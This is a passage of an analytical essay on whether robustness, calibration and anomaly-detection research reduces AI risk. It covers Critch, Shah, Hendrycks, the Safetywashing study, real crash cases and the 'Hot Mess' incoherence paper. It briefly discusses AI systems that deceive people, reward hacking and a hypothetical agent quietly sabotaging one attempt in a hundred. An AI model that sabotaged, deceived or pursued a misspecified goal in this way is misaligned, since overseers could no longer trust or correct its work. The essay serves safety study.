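Critch's own post gives a similar problem as the main reason that the field has educational value. Suppose that AI systems perform some operation a million times, such as taking over a task from a person, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. To be 55% sure that every operation goes well, people would need each one to have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe. Critch asks how anyone could know this after 1,000 successes in a controlled setting, when the setting keeps changing. Even in a constant setting, 1,000 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which is 5,000 times the acceptable rate.

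Critch's reply to Christiano dealt with deployment and did not answer this argument. Christiano seems right that alignment depends on solving this problem, because a system that behaves well only under test conditions is not safely aligned. But that doesn't show that current research is solving it. Most of the field's benchmarks measure whether a classifier labels or rejects photographs correctly, and detectors that do well on them missed a change in a coin's position.

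### Turning research into rules

In another comment on the post, Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote DeepMind's paper on goal misgeneralization, defended robustness research using Critch's own theory of how research helps. Critch thinks that computer scientists can do the most good by anticipating what society will demand of AI and showing that companies could comply, since a company can more easily dismiss a rule if nobody knows how to satisfy it. Shah pointed out that most such demands will be for AI systems to have some loosely described property, such as fairness. Researchers would have to work out which behaviour counts as fair, train systems to behave that way, and use robustness research to ensure that they do so in every situation. Shah expected that within a decade this combination would make it possible to comply with a rule that language systems should almost never deceive people into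 thinking they are human.

Such a rule changes the result of the deployment example. Suppose regulators see the 8-point gain and raise the required reliability from 80 to 88. With the research, the company still deploys after five years, and the system is 8 points more reliable. Without the research, meeting the same rule would take seven years, and the company could argue that the rule was unreasonable. Research can therefore make deployed systems safer even if companies consider only reliability, as long as someone raises the standard.

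Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of techniques is delaying regulation. Regulators can already require such companies to document how they develop and test a product, and can keep it off the market if the process is inadequate. Holtman saw no technical obstacle to applying the same rules to other powerful AI systems.

Shah also disagreed with Critch about the relative size of the risks. Shah had put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra. The estimate was that low mainly because companies already have strong incentives to prevent such a failure. The two may agree about incentives, but Critch thought governance would be the much harder problem, while Shah was far more optimistic that ordinary institutions would cope.

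### Accidents too rare for the market to prevent

*Concrete Problems* argued that experiments on current systems would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Five years later, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote it, published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini (Hendrycks et al., 2021). *Unsolved Problems* divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which includes protecting AI systems from cyberattacks. Monitoring covers both anomaly detection and calibration.

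They agree that companies have reasons to make their systems partly robust, but argue that these incentives don't extend to rare events outside past experience, and that competition encourages companies to cut corners. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing designed in a hurry to keep up with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

A company can have too little incentive to prevent rare disasters, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but a company worth $10 billion has an expected loss of only $1 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a hundredth of what prevention is worth to everyone else.

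This is a good reply to the claim that industry will do the work anyway. It also weakens the claim that the work speeds up deployment. If a company doesn't test for a rare event, making the system robust to that event can't bring the release forward, as in the last row of the deployment table. But the company also has little reason to adopt the improvement unless a regulator, insurer or customer insists on it.

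Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend moving beyond classifiers to study "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight chooses the wrong destination. Such errors resemble goal misgeneralization, so they treat robustness and wrong goals as partly overlapping subjects.

### The same agenda with extinction in view

In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained how many of the same research areas could reduce existential risk. They wrote that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". A paper that mentions only cars and hospitals may therefore have been motivated by larger risks, but a researcher's concern about extinction doesn't make a method useful for preventing it.

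The post rates anomaly detection three out of three for importance. Detectors might reveal AI systems already causing small-scale harm, systems that deceive people, or users who have found a new way to misuse a model. They could also act as tripwires around a system that its developers don't yet trust. Calibration gets two out of three. Hendrycks and his co-author compare it to accurate dials in a chemical plant, because operators who learn to ignore faulty dials will also ignore real warnings.

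They also list objections. A detector is useless if it identifies a rogue system only when it is too late to stop it, and even an early warning does not improve the system's goals. Better detection could also make totalitarian rule easier. However, they think progress in AI alone will not solve the problem, because detecting anomalies would remain difficult even for a classifier with perfect accuracy on ordinary images.

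They also argue that most research on anomaly detection doesn't make AI more capable, because it takes a trained model as given and looks for a better anomaly score. That doesn't fully answer Critch, because a manufacturer may start selling a car once it has a detector that signals when the driver should take over, even though the detector doesn't improve the car's vision.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

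In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

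Finally, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark:

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in safety, the correlation is 90%. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, it is 30%. The researchers treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

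| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Resistance to gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Brier score, ImageNet | 98.5% |
| Brier score, language models | 95.5% |
| Calibration error, ImageNet | 15.2% |
| Calibration error, language models | 20.1% |
| MT-Bench (helpfulness in conversation) | 78.7% |

In every row, a positive figure means that more capable models tend to be safer by that measure. Calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. In the calibration figures for language models, capability is measured by accuracy on a test of general knowledge.

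The two measures of calibration disagree because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with constant confidence scores about 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time and 0.24 if it is right 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calibration error for comparing different models. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing ways to calibrate the same model.

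The ImageNet-A result supports Critch's view of incentives, because developers who build better image classifiers will also improve on the dataset's difficult photographs. Calibration error and resistance to attack don't follow the same pattern, so "robustness and uncertainty" is too broad a category to accept or dismiss as a whole. Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection because they thought it had no well-established benchmark, so their results don't show how valuable OOD detectors are.

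A benchmark can correlate strongly with capability even when the problem it measures is far from solved, because the correlation compares only the models' ranks. It would be just as high if the best model failed on half the images. The researchers also note that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useful. A test of how often a model uses the letter "e" might have a low correlation with capability too.

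Ren and colleagues are as critical of alignment research as of robustness benchmarks. They found that common alignment benchmarks mostly measured capability, and they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. But benchmarks such as MT-Bench measure whether people like a model's answers, while most alignment researchers worry more that a model could score very well on helpfulness and still pursue an unintended goal in a new setting. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

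### Crashes and the companies behind them

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticise the 2016 agenda from the opposite direction, arguing that it pays too little attention to how real systems fail today. They compare three of its five problems with actual cases. Distribution shift is not one of the three, but two of the cases involve cars that failed to recognise what was in front of them.

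Kendall and Gal used the Tesla crash of May 2016 to argue for uncertainty estimates. But US accident investigators put part of the blame on the driver's overreliance on automation, and found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could monitor operators but rarely did, and the investigators named the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause.

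An uncertainty estimate might have helped in either case, but only if the car or the person behind the wheel had responded to it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research focuses too much on what a developer controls, such as the reward function or the training data, and too little on engineering practice and the people a system affects. Critch made a similar complaint about robustness research but praised one exception, a 2018 paper by Dietterich on robust human organisations, which had only eight citations two years later.

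Their third case is an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, on which a hospital in Houston had spent $62 million. In 2018, doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer after a new drug had dramatic effects in a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had the disease. Four patients were too few to change the system's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe discuss this case under a different heading, but it is also a particularly difficult kind of distribution shift, because the right treatment had changed while the patients looked the same as before. A detector that examined only the patients' data would have found nothing unusual.

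A handful of cases can't show how often organisations rather than models are to blame. In both crashes the perception system failed, and a more reliable one might have prevented them. The cases are better evidence that a technical safeguard works only if the organisation uses it. This should apply to an AI laboratory as much as to a car company, since a warning about a dangerous model is useful only if someone has the authority and time to stop the model.

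### Whether capable models fail at random

The value of reliability research also depends on how advanced AI is likely to fail. The old tools for dealing with unreliable machines may help a great deal if failures are mostly erratic, but much less if a system consistently pursues the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure dominates.

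They gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. Measured by squared error, three invented models would score as follows.

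| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks also tended to be harder, but when the researchers compared attempts at the same task, longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about as successful as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

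In a separate test, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

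Several critics disputed this within weeks. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that larger models were more coherent in most of the settings tested, but the abstract emphasises the exceptions. RobertM also accuses the researchers of switching between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

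The last row of the table shows why the definition matters. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability ε and is otherwise right, its incoherence is 1 − ε. An agent that sabotaged its work in one attempt out of 100, always following the same careful plan, would score 99%, even though most people would call its behaviour in that attempt coherent and dangerous. A failure with high variance doesn't happen every time, but it can still be purposeful.

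The distinction still has practical value because repetition can reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a variance of 0.6 and a squared bias of 0.2, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.06 and incoherence from 75% to 23%. The remaining error is mostly systematic, like the errors shared by every member of a reward-model ensemble. Agents often can't use this remedy because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

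### Where researchers now place the main danger

Hägele and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, think alignment remains a concern even if models fail incoherently. They divide bias into a model's failure to pursue its training objective and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they assumed this gap was negligible. They worry that if the objective were badly specified, the gap would become the main source of error as more capable models reduced the others. They therefore consider research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important. Calibration and OOD detection don't correct a wrong objective, although a detector might reveal some of its effects.

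In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Critch continued to emphasise society as a whole, attributing the largest share of the risk to problems other than a single AI system having the wrong objective for its users or creators. Aligning each system better with its user might hasten a disaster by increasing competition between the systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate four ways a catastrophe could begin: a misaligned system acting on its own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies to deploy unsafe systems. A local failure would then have to spread, withstand every attempt to stop it, and leave people unable to recover. They argue that each step requires its own evidence, and that research on distribution shift can show particular ways AI can fail but not how likely extinction is.

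Evidence that a detector catches one kind of failure doesn't show how much it reduces the total risk. The detector might stop a misaligned system early on one route to harm and make no difference on another. For example, if someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, the system may be working as intended, and greater robustness would make it more useful to the attacker.
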